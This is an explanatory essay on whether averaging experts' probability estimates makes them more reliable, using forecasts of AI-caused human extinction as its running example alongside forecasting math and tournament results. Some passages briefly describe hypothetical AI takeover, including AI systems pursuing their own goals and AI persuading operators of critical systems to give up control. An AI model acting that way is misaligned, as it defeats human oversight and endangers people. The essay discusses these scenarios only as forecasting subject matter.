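# Does pooling expert probability estimates make them more reliable? The dispute over forecasts of human extinction

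## What it means to pool experts' probabilities

Pooling, or aggregation, means combining several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. The simplest method is to take the ordinary average. If three engineers put the chance of a dam failing at 10%, 20% and 60%, the pooled figure is 30%. People pool estimates when experts disagree and no measurement can settle the matter in time. Whether the pooled figure deserves more trust than the individual estimates is a question for all forecasting, but it is hardest to answer for an event that has never happened. The dispute here is about human extinction, especially extinction caused by AI.

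Figures for that event reached the general press in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on whether AI systems will act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". In the same week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express noted in *AI could kill all humans* that Hubinger was giving his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he rated the risk from present models as low. The Irish Times, however, moved the deadline to 2030 and credited the forecast to a "whistleblower", and L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, credited it to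 Coxon. Hubinger's ten years run to 2036 and the earlier date was Coxon's, so the two statements had probably merged in the retelling.

A p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In October Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the probability of the same event over the same ten years at one in three, as EconoTimes reported in *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

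Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave figures for loss of control over AI and for AI takeover, not for extinction. In September he estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In a November lecture, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said that developing AI by the fastest and easiest route would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and he thinks many people would probably die in one. He hopes the real probability is much lower because developers will not take that route.

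Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected a wider range of estimates for the news site Axios. Elon Musk has said around 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded the AI company AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner points out that some of these people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

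In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers. Training in mathematics does not make the question much easier. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He remarks that in some circles, a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position.

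One way to pool experts' probabilities is to average them. Hubinger, Hinton and Turner each estimated the probability that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Their figures average about 18% if Hubinger's "more than 10%" is counted as 10%. This average is easy to calculate, but it is much less clear what a reader learns from it.

### Probability for an event that happens once

Many probabilities describe frequencies. An insurer who gives a driver a 5% chance of an accident this year means that about one in twenty similar drivers will have one. Human extinction has no such frequency because it can happen only once. Its probability has to be a degree of belief, a number that expresses how confident someone is that it will happen.

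An older school of thought held that the evidence determines a single rational degree of belief. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief*, that view can lead to contradictory results. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed that the laws of probability follow from a person's preferences among gambles. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later summed up a similar view in the slogan "probability does not exist". Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, stresses that de Finetti was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world, as mass is. Probabilities can still express how confident someone is.

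We can measure how likely someone thinks extinction is by comparing it with a random draw from an urn that holds one red ball and nine white ones. Someone who thinks extinction by 2036 is exactly as likely as drawing the red ball has a probability of 10%, and someone who thinks the red ball is more likely has a lower probability. This comparison works better than a bet, because nobody would be left to collect if extinction happened.

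Putting a number on a single event can also prevent misunderstanding. David Spiegelhalter's essay *Why Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024) recounts that in 1961 the American military gave a planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, but the report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". The Bay of Pigs invasion went ahead and failed.

Degrees of belief have to obey some rules. A person who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity by 2036 cannot consistently give extinction from all causes 5% by the same date. But two people can obey every rule and still disagree as much as LeCun and Yampolskiy do. According to the essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, rival ways of thinking about AI risk each give their own probability, and we cannot tell from the data now coming in which way is right. In *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist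 writes that the percentages express confidence and that readers are wrong to treat them like lottery odds. Christiano said of his own figures that he knew of no quantitative model or reference class (a set of past cases from which to take a frequency), so any number was somebody's subjective opinion.

### How to score a probability

Subjective probabilities can still be criticized. FlowingData's *Probability does not exist* quotes Spiegelhalter as saying that he would prove a poor judge of probability if he claimed to be 99.9% certain that he could fly off his roof. We can check probabilities against what happens, though it usually takes many of them to show who is good at giving them.

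Forecasters often restate a probability as odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1−p). A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1:9. Odds make differences between probabilities near zero easier to see. Moving from 0.1% to 1% adds less than one percentage point but raises the odds about tenfold, from 1:999 to 1:99.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. A forecaster who says 10% on 200 occasions is well calibrated if about 20 of the events happen. If 60 happen, the forecaster's estimates were too low, since the events occurred 30% of the time. Good calibration doesn't by itself make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

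Two scores also reward forecasters for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. On both, a score nearer zero is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 10% scores ln 0.1, or −2.30, if the event happens.

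| Stated probability | Odds | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.998 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | −0.001 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Under both scores, forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. If events of some type happen one time in ten, a forecaster who says 10% each time gets an average Brier score of 0.09, while one who says 30% gets a worse 0.13. The scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. When an event does happen, the Brier score differs little between someone who said 10% (0.81) and someone who said 0.1% (0.998). The logarithmic score is three times as bad for the second person, and it would be minus infinity for someone who said 0%.

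A forecast can be scored only once its outcome is known. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist best known for testing experts' predictions, asks forecasters to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Tim Harford noted in his Financial Times column in September 2026 that waiting is not fully satisfactory when the forecast is of human extinction. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project involving Tetlock, therefore has AI systems forecast disasters of many sizes, starting from a thousand deaths or the loss of a billion pounds. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters. For the largest, AI killing about a tenth of the world's population, the forecasts Harford cites are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

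### Random error and shared bias

Averaging experts' estimates tends to reduce random error but does not remove shared bias. Suppose 40% of a hospital's patients with some illness come back within a month, and twenty-five doctors estimate that share without looking at the records. Each has treated different patients and remembers them differently, so their answers scatter. This is random error, which differs from person to person. Averaging the answers tends to cancel it, because some guesses are too high and others too low. Suppose also that all the doctors remember the returning patients better than those who stayed well, which pushes all their answers upwards. This is shared bias, an error that every member of a panel makes in the same direction, so it remains in the average.

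The arithmetic is short. Let b be the shared bias, s the typical size (the standard deviation) of one doctor's random error, and n the number of doctors. If the random errors are independent of one another, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + s²/n.

If the doctors share a bias of 10 percentage points and each also makes random errors of 20, a single doctor will typically miss by about 22 points. The average of all 25 estimates will typically miss by about 11. The average of a thousand would still miss by about 10, because adding doctors reduces only the random error.

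Someone has to check the doctors' estimates against the records to detect the bias. The estimates scatter around 50%, exactly as they would if the true share were 50% and the doctors were unbiased. For AI extinction there are no records, so close agreement among experts would fit an accurate panel and a biased one equally well.

### What "more reliable" can mean

Amanda Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that combining expert predictions does not necessarily make them more reliable. Whether that is true depends largely on what "reliable" means, and the word has at least four meanings here.

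"More reliable" can mean having a smaller expected error than one expert picked at random. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 50%, and their pooled estimate is 30%. If the event happens, the experts' Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, and the pooled estimate scores 0.49. If it does not happen, the experts score 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, and the pooled estimate scores 0.09. The pooled estimate beats the experts' average in both cases. The better expert beats the pooled estimate each time, but a reader could not have known beforehand which expert that would be.

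It can also mean good calibration, where events given a 10% probability by the pool happen about one time in ten. Calibration is a property of a method over many questions, so it can't be judged from a single forecast. The hospital panel would probably not be well calibrated, since doctors who overestimate the probability of one illness may well do the same for the next, but their average would still be more accurate than the estimate of a doctor chosen at random.

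A third reader may want stability, meaning that a different panel chosen in the same way would give nearly the same answer. Large panels give stable answers. Pooled estimates from other panels of 25 doctors would typically be within about 4 points of 50%, but they would still be about 10 points too high.

"Reliable" can also mean that the number comes with a justification that others can check. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could redo the sum, so Graunt needed no panel and nobody had to trust his judgement or know his reputation.

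People who argue about pooling often mean different things. One person may say that the pooled figure of 18% from Hubinger, Hinton and Turner is a safer guess than the figure of any one of them picked arbitrarily. Another may object that nobody can show why the answer is 18% and not 2%. The objection may be sound, but it does not refute the first claim, which is only that the pooled figure has a lower expected error.

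Defenders of pooling hold that the combined estimate is more reliable than almost any single expert's. Critics, including Shendruk and Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), hold that combining estimates only averages guesses when nobody has evidence. Others think pooling is worthwhile if it gives more weight to people whose forecasts have proved accurate when tested, or if it reports the range of estimates alongside or instead of a single figure.

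## The case that pooling makes estimates more reliable

The best-known evidence for pooling comes from a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors competed for prizes by guessing how much a live ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Some were butchers and farmers with long practice at judging cattle, while others had little basis for a guess. In *Vox Populi*, the statistician Francis Galton (1907) reported that the middle guess, or median, of the 787 usable entries was 1,207 pounds. The dressed ox weighed 1,198 pounds, so the median was off by less than 1%. Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of entrants would have thought any other figure too high or too low.

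Both of Galton's numbers were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found a median of 1,208 pounds and a true weight of 1,197. The mean of the guesses, which Galton published only after a reader of the journal *Nature* raised the matter, was also 1,197, even though the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. Only one of the 787 entrants named the exact weight, and nobody could have identified that entrant before the weighing. Still, a single ox is weak evidence, because an exact match is partly luck and the median of the same guesses missed by 11 pounds.

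Sixty years after Galton, Bates and Granger (1969) gave a more general argument for pooling in *The Combination of Forecasts*. They thought it unwise for anyone who wants accuracy to discard the worse of two forecasts, as people usually do, because it nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may be based on facts that the better forecast leaves out, or on a different assumption about how the same facts are related. They tried the idea on two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that a combined set could have a lower mean squared error than either.

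Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, describes another of their examples, an index of gas, electricity and water output from 1950 to 1965. One method assumed that output grows by the same amount every year, and the other by the same percentage. The squared errors of the first method add up to 263.3 and those of the second to 84.4. A blend with 16% of the weight on the first method and 84% on the second lowers the total to 78.8, so including the first method reduced the error even though its own total was about three times that of the second. In 1964, when the index stood at 137, the first method gave 130.9, the second 137.9 and the blend 136.7.

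The gain in this example is small, and it depends on weights that could be calculated only with all sixteen years of errors. Clements also shows that correcting the second method's tendency to overshoot, using only the errors known at the time, reduces its total to 77.0 without combining it with the first. When forecasters can measure a bias, removing it may help more than combining forecasts.

If two unbiased forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, their average has half the expected squared error of either one, though the gain shrinks as the errors become more alike. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) reviewed more than 200 works on the subject and called the results "virtually unanimous" that combining improves accuracy. Simple averages often did about as well as elaborate weighting schemes. In a contest that covered 1,001 economic series, the simple average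 did better than the one other combining method tested. Pooling doesn't seem to require a large panel. One of the studies Clemen describes got most of the improvement from the first two or three forecasts, and another recommended consulting between 6 and 20 people.

### Why the average beats the typical member

Clemen also describes a 1924 experiment in which the psychologist Gordon had people rank objects by weight. Gordon found that the averaged rankings were at least as accurate as the best person's. After some twenty years of debate, researchers concluded that the effect was statistical rather than psychological. Much of the case for pooling relies on arithmetic of this kind, and the central result can be proved in a few lines.

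Let y be the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let p be one expert's probability and m the average of all the experts' probabilities. We can split each expert's error into the error of the average and the expert's distance from the average:

p − y = (m − y) + (p − m).

Squaring both sides gives

(p − y)² = (m − y)² + (p − m)² + 2(m − y)(p − m).

Now take the average of each term over all the experts. The first term on the right is the same for everyone. The last term disappears, because the experts' distances above and below their own average cancel out. The middle term becomes the variance of their answers, which is the average squared distance from m. Rearranging, we get

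squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their answers.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to a 1994 machine learning paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. Scott Page, who writes on collective judgement, calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem, according to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023). *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that the identity also holds when some experts get more weight than others, provided that every average in it uses the same weights.

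Suppose three experts give an event probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. Their answers differ from the mean of 50% by 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the variance is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. The pooled forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25, which is the average error minus the variance (0.31 − 0.06). If the experts had said 20%, 25% and 30% instead, pooling would have barely improved on their average error.

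| Experts' probabilities | Pooled | Average squared error of the members | Variance | Squared error of the pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 80% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 20%, 25%, 30% | 25% | 0.5642 | 0.0017 | 0.5625 |

The variance depends only on the experts' answers, so the gain is the same whether or not the event happens. If it had not happened, the second panel's members would have scored 0.0642 on average and their pooled forecast 0.0625, again a gain of 0.0017. Anyone can therefore calculate pooling's gain over the typical member before the outcome is known, even if nobody ever learns the outcome.

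Here the "typical member's" score means the average of the members' scores, which is also the expected score of a member picked at random. The pooled forecast never scores worse than this average, and it scores better whenever the members disagree. This is true whether or not the members are competent, honest or independent. Experts who copy each other disagree less, so pooling improves their score less.

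Because the identity is so general, it doesn't show that a forecast is good. Yudkowsky points out in *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* that it would still hold if someone weighed the experts on a scale and read the results as forecasts of the oil price in dollars. An average can also beat the typical member and still be a poor forecast. When the event happened, the second panel's pooled forecast scored 0.5625, worse than the 0.25 that a person who knew nothing would have scored by saying 50%. The average may also do worse than the best member. In the first panel, the expert who said 80% scored 0.04, far better than the pool.

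Yudkowsky's other objection is that the result depends on how one measures error. If error were the plain distance from the outcome, the members of the first panel would miss by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, or 0.5 on average. The pooled forecast would also miss by 0.5, so pooling would not reduce the error. If error were the square root of the distance, the members' average error would be 0.68 and the pooled forecast's would be 0.71, so pooling would increase the error. Yudkowsky's own example requires everyone to miss in the same direction, which always happens with a yes-or-no event because nobody can give a probability above 1 or below 0.

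Defenders of pooling can fairly reply that neither of those measures rewards honesty. Someone who believed an event had a 30% chance would expect to score best by saying 0%. The Brier score, which uses squared error, and the logarithmic score do reward honesty, and under both the average estimate does at least as well as the typical member. Choosing squared error is therefore less arbitrary than it looks.

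Over a series of questions, a pool can also beat every member, because different people are right on different questions. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave them 90% and 30%, and the other gave them 30% and 90%, so each has an average Brier score of 0.25. The pooled forecast is 60% for both events and scores a better 0.16. Finding out how often real forecasters complement each other in this way takes data, such as the results of forecasting tournaments.

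### What forecasting tournaments found

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five university-based teams forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with forecasts gathered from volunteers on the internet. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that the first year began with 2,246 participants and that 199 questions closed over the first two years. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers until a question closed.

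The Good Judgment Project pooled individual estimates to produce its official forecasts. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) reports that these forecasts beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, which seems to mean that their Brier scores were lower by those percentages. They beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%. The project also did 25% to 30% better than a prediction market whose traders were intelligence analysts with access to classified information. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability.

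Pooling alone did not produce these margins. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, compared their pooled forecasts with a plain average of an outside group's answers, so both sets of forecasts were pooled. The project had keener volunteers, trained some of them in probability, put some into teams and used a better formula for combining their answers.

The comparison with individuals bears more directly on whether to trust a panel. The project added up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its Brier scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the usual figures for a yes-or-no question. On that scale, random guessing would have scored 0.53 in the second year, and the best individual, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14. Kokotajlo reports that the project's pooled forecasts did at least as well as the best of the superforecasters, the top 2% of its volunteers. Pooling achieved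 this without anyone having to identify the best forecasters in advance, which a reader in 2011 could not have done among some two thousand strangers.

Ungar and colleagues found that accuracy depended on both how forecasters worked and how their forecasts were combined. They randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, to work alone while seeing what others predicted, to trade in a prediction market, or to discuss the questions in teams of 15 to 20. Teams and markets were both more accurate than an average of the forecasts of people working alone. The most accurate method was to average the teams' forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and then push the result away from 50%, a step called extremizing. The median came a close second to this kind of adjusted average. Averages without the adjustment, the kind the identity describes, were less accurate than averages with it.

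The random assignment and the fixed scoring rule make this unusually strong evidence about human judgement, but only on a limited kind of question. The organisers chose questions to which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, and most of them concerned events less than a year away. Kokotajlo, who was interested in forecasts about advanced AI, acknowledged that the results don't directly show how predictable that subject is.

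More recent contests have tested pooling on AI systems. In early 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament for 173 AI forecasting programs, or bots, and had ten professional forecasters answer 99 of the same questions. It combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of ten leading bots into another, using the median on yes-or-no questions. The professionals' team won by 1.25 points, a margin too small to rule out chance, compared with about 20 points a year earlier. But nine of the ten professionals individually finished above every bot in total points, so the bots looked much closer to human level as a team than individually.

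Metaculus also scored bot teams of different sizes against the professionals' team. The best single bot trailed by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2, so pooling removed roughly half the gap. The results were too noisy to show which of these small sizes was best. Scores began to fall beyond ten members, and a team of all 173 bots did clearly worse. The identity helps to explain this, although it is exact only for means and Metaculus mostly used medians. Adding weak forecasters raises the members' average error, and after a point the variety they add no longer makes up for it.

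Aitchison and colleagues studied which AI forecasts are worth combining. They gave five AI models 113 yes-or-no questions from the spring 2025 Metaculus tournament and scored them on a scale where answering 50% every time earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Blending GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, because their answers were very similar. Blending in an open model that they had trained on forecasting questions gained about 2.7 points.

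They then tried every possible team of five forecasts with no more than three from any one model. The best team drew on four of the five models. Leaving out Grok 4 worsened that team's score by about 1.7 points, more than leaving out any other member. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it helped the team because its answers differed from the others'. The researchers chose and scored the best team on the same questions and gave no margins of error, so the figures are rough. The ranking is what one would expect from the identity, since the models were about equally accurate and differed mainly in how much variety they added.

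### Applying the argument to extinction

No tournament can score a forecast of human extinction in the same way, so defenders of pooling ask what someone who ignores the panel would use instead. Suppose a government can pay 1 billion pounds for a safeguard that would prevent a loss of 100 billion. If it only wants to minimise expected losses, it should pay when the chance of the loss is above 1%. Officials who refuse because nobody can know the probability are still acting as though it were below 1%. Their decision still depends on someone's judgement, usually their own.

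On this view, the lack of evidence is no reason to prefer one person's estimate to a panel's. Christiano said that he knew of no quantitative model or reference class for his figures, but every other forecaster of AI takeover has the same problem, including those who think the risk is tiny. Although pooling cannot supply the missing evidence, it can reduce the damage from happening to rely on the wrong person.

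From the identity, we can calculate how much pooling improves the score. The estimates from Hubinger, Hinton and Turner, counted as 10%, 10% and one in three, again serve as an example. If humanity survives, the three will have an average Brier score of 0.044, and their pooled estimate of about 18% will score 0.032. If it does not, the scores will be 0.688 and 0.676. In either case, the pooled score is 0.012 lower than the expected score of an estimate chosen at random from the three. That is a reduction of more than a quarter if humanity survives and of less than 2% if it does not.

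The comparison is only with the members of the panel. If humanity survives, an outside reader who put the chance of extinction at 2% will score better than all three members and their average. The defenders must therefore also argue that readers should think of themselves as one more member of the panel, with no special claim to be right. Yudkowsky, who goes on to reject this challenge, asks how people can justify keeping their own estimate unless they know they have done better than average, and how far they can trust that belief when nearly everyone holds it.

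He replies that sticking to one's own opinion may not be like picking a member of the group at random. Someone who has studied the arguments closely, or found a mistake in everyone else's reasoning, has a reason to depart from the average. Defenders of pooling can accept this and ask for a reason that others could check. A record of accurate forecasts would qualify. Nobody has such a record for extinction itself, but some shorter-range questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest on threats to humanity, now have answers.

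Without a test of that kind, a person's feeling that they understand the problem better than others is weak grounds for an exemption, because people with opposite views can feel this equally strongly. LeCun and Yampolskiy could each refuse to move towards the average because he thinks the other has misunderstood AI, and at least one of them would be badly wrong. The defenders argue that an outsider who cannot tell which one is wrong has more reason to use the pooled estimate than to pick a side.

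## The case that pooling only averages guesses

Critics of pooled extinction estimates think the experts are much like people guessing the weight of an ox without ever having seen one or heard how big one is. Galton's 787 entrants could all look at the ox. If 787 people without that knowledge had guessed instead, their average would be stable and closer to the true weight than their typical guess, but a butcher would learn nothing from it. Shendruk calls the average of the experts' extinction estimates "a single baseless number".

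The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They republished it in October 2026 because p(doom) was influencing public debate more than ever, while the estimates, in their view, had become no more rigorous. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence. They know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right: point to past cases, derive the figure from a theory, or ask people to trust the forecaster's judgement.

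### Past cases and theories

Insurers rely on past cases, and even they have to decide which drivers count as similar. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this choice always involves intuition. For car accidents, it might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder, though Tetlock has argued that even an unprecedented event, such as a Greek exit from the eurozone, can be compared with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps answer the main questions, which are whether anyone can build AI far more capable than people and whether people would then lose control of it.

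A reader commenting on the essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology proposed another class: meetings between peoples with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That class makes the risk look high, while the class of new technologies makes it look tiny because none has destroyed the world so far. Cosmos Institute, citing the philosopher Alan Hájek, says that people who treat probability as a degree of belief face this problem too, since they still have to decide what kind of event they are judging. A pooled estimate mixes the answers from different classes according to how many panel members favour each, without settling which class is right.

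A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In 1942, before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether one could set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts that Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the air would dissipate it. The first test went ahead three years later.

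Scientists can use both methods to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which become less frequent as their energy rises, and can extend that pattern to impacts larger than any on record. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, to estimate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The frequency of impacts at that energy gives the risk of a global catastrophe. Two scientists who get different answers can go through the steps and find where they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event, whereas the risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it.

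In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal applies the same kind of extension to terrorism. Researchers had compiled a list of more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years. The death tolls followed a power law, in which every tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending the pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The observed pattern covers three powers of ten, and the extension adds seven more. The exponent, which sets how quickly attacks become rarer as deaths rise, also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven powers of ten, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

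A count of deaths from AI would include far fewer cases, and it would cover present systems, while the worry is about future ones. The same doubt applies to the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that forecasts AI disasters that kill a thousand or more people. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that we might well learn something about the larger risks from the smaller losses. We can do so only if large disasters happen in roughly the same way as small ones.

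Some attempts at a theory of AI risk estimate how much computing an AI as capable as a person would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption far shakier than those in the asteroid model, and the approach doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI. Others break the event into steps. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave 95% to the arrival of AI with human-level general abilities, 65% to developers building powerful AI agents before anyone has made them easy to control, 20% to the control methods then failing, 50% to such agents being able to take over, and 15% to no friendly AI stopping them. The product is just under 1%. Changing the last three figures to 40%, 75% and 40% raises it above 7%.

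Splitting a question into parts can help, but here the forecaster has to guess the probability of each part. Splitting can also mislead. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming even odds at each of six stages. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking how closely the stages were linked, since a candidate who survives the early ones has shown strengths that help in the later ones.

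Malcolm Sharpe, a reader who commented when the newsletter was still called AI Snake Oil, saw a different weakness in the comparison with asteroids. Scientists can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and then estimate how much a deflection programme would help. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human action, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. If one expert assumes that governments will step in and another assumes that they won't, averaging their figures doesn't estimate the risk under either assumption.

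### Judgement without evidence

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judgement needs one of those foundations too, and that calling a probability subjective merely excuses the forecaster from explaining it. They cite the reasons participants wrote down in the XPT. The forecasters had months to think and could earn money by persuading one another, but they mostly speculated about how AI might kill everyone, as other people do. Their suggestions were that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to give up control, or might cool the planet to make computers run faster and wipe out humanity by accident. They also suggested that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

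They argue that a good record on other subjects does not make such forecasts credible, just as nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced an alien landing. They also calculate that ordinary scoring can hardly detect a habit of overestimating very rare events. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom has stressed, even a forecaster with a sound model would have to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. The model cannot be used to estimate that chance, so the final figure is always partly a guess.

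The blogger Scott Alexander has often defended giving probabilities to events like this. In his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he argues that numbers prevent the kind of misunderstanding that preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion. If a space agency hears that a Mars landing by 2050 is "unlikely", it cannot know whether that means 5% or 25%. He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much its author knows. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should give heads a 50% chance, and so should someone who knows that the coin is biased but not which way. Readers can ask separately how much evidence there is for the number.

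A product manager at Metaculus made a similar case against Narayanan and Kapoor, pointing to vague words such as "negligible" in their own essay. Numbers can confuse people as well. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that experts were bewildered when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

These replies defend stating probabilities, but they give no reason to pool them, since they would work just as well if only one person had an opinion about AI. They also do not answer much of the original complaint. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about unique events in general, but they object to this particular forecast and to its use in public policy. Cosmos Institute makes the same point. It argues that if people multiply a p(doom) by the value of the future to decide where money goes, the estimate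 should meet the same standards as other inputs to policy, and that they should stop using it this way if it is only a rough way of conveying an opinion.

### Errors that averaging keeps

In a brief discussion of pooling, Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear why combining forecasts should improve accuracy when most of the forecasters may share the same biases and none has a basis for a reliable estimate. This goes too far as a claim about expected scores, because the average has a better Brier score than the typical member, whatever the members know. But the improvement may be of little use. Suppose someone with all the relevant evidence would put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, and three experts say 5%, 10% and 15%. Their average is 10%, which is still 1,000 times too high.

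A forecast's expected Brier score exceeds the best possible score by the square of the forecast's distance from 0.01%. This avoidable error averages 0.0116 for the three experts and is 0.0100 for their pooled estimate of 10%. Pooling removes about a seventh of the avoidable error, but the pooled estimate is a thousand times too high.

titotal describes a habit of mind that could produce this kind of error. A man called Ed has to say, without looking anything up, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 0.007%, so Ed's modest-sounding answer is some 700 times too high. He has in effect given at least 5% to anything he knows little about. A hundred people who reason as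 Ed does will have an average of 5%, and they will agree so closely that they may look well informed.

In titotal's example, Ed is wrong because he did not consult the known frequency of eruptions of that size. Estimates of 5% for AI may not all come from the same mistake, since nobody can look up the answer for AI. The example shows how a panel could go badly wrong, but it does not show that this one has.

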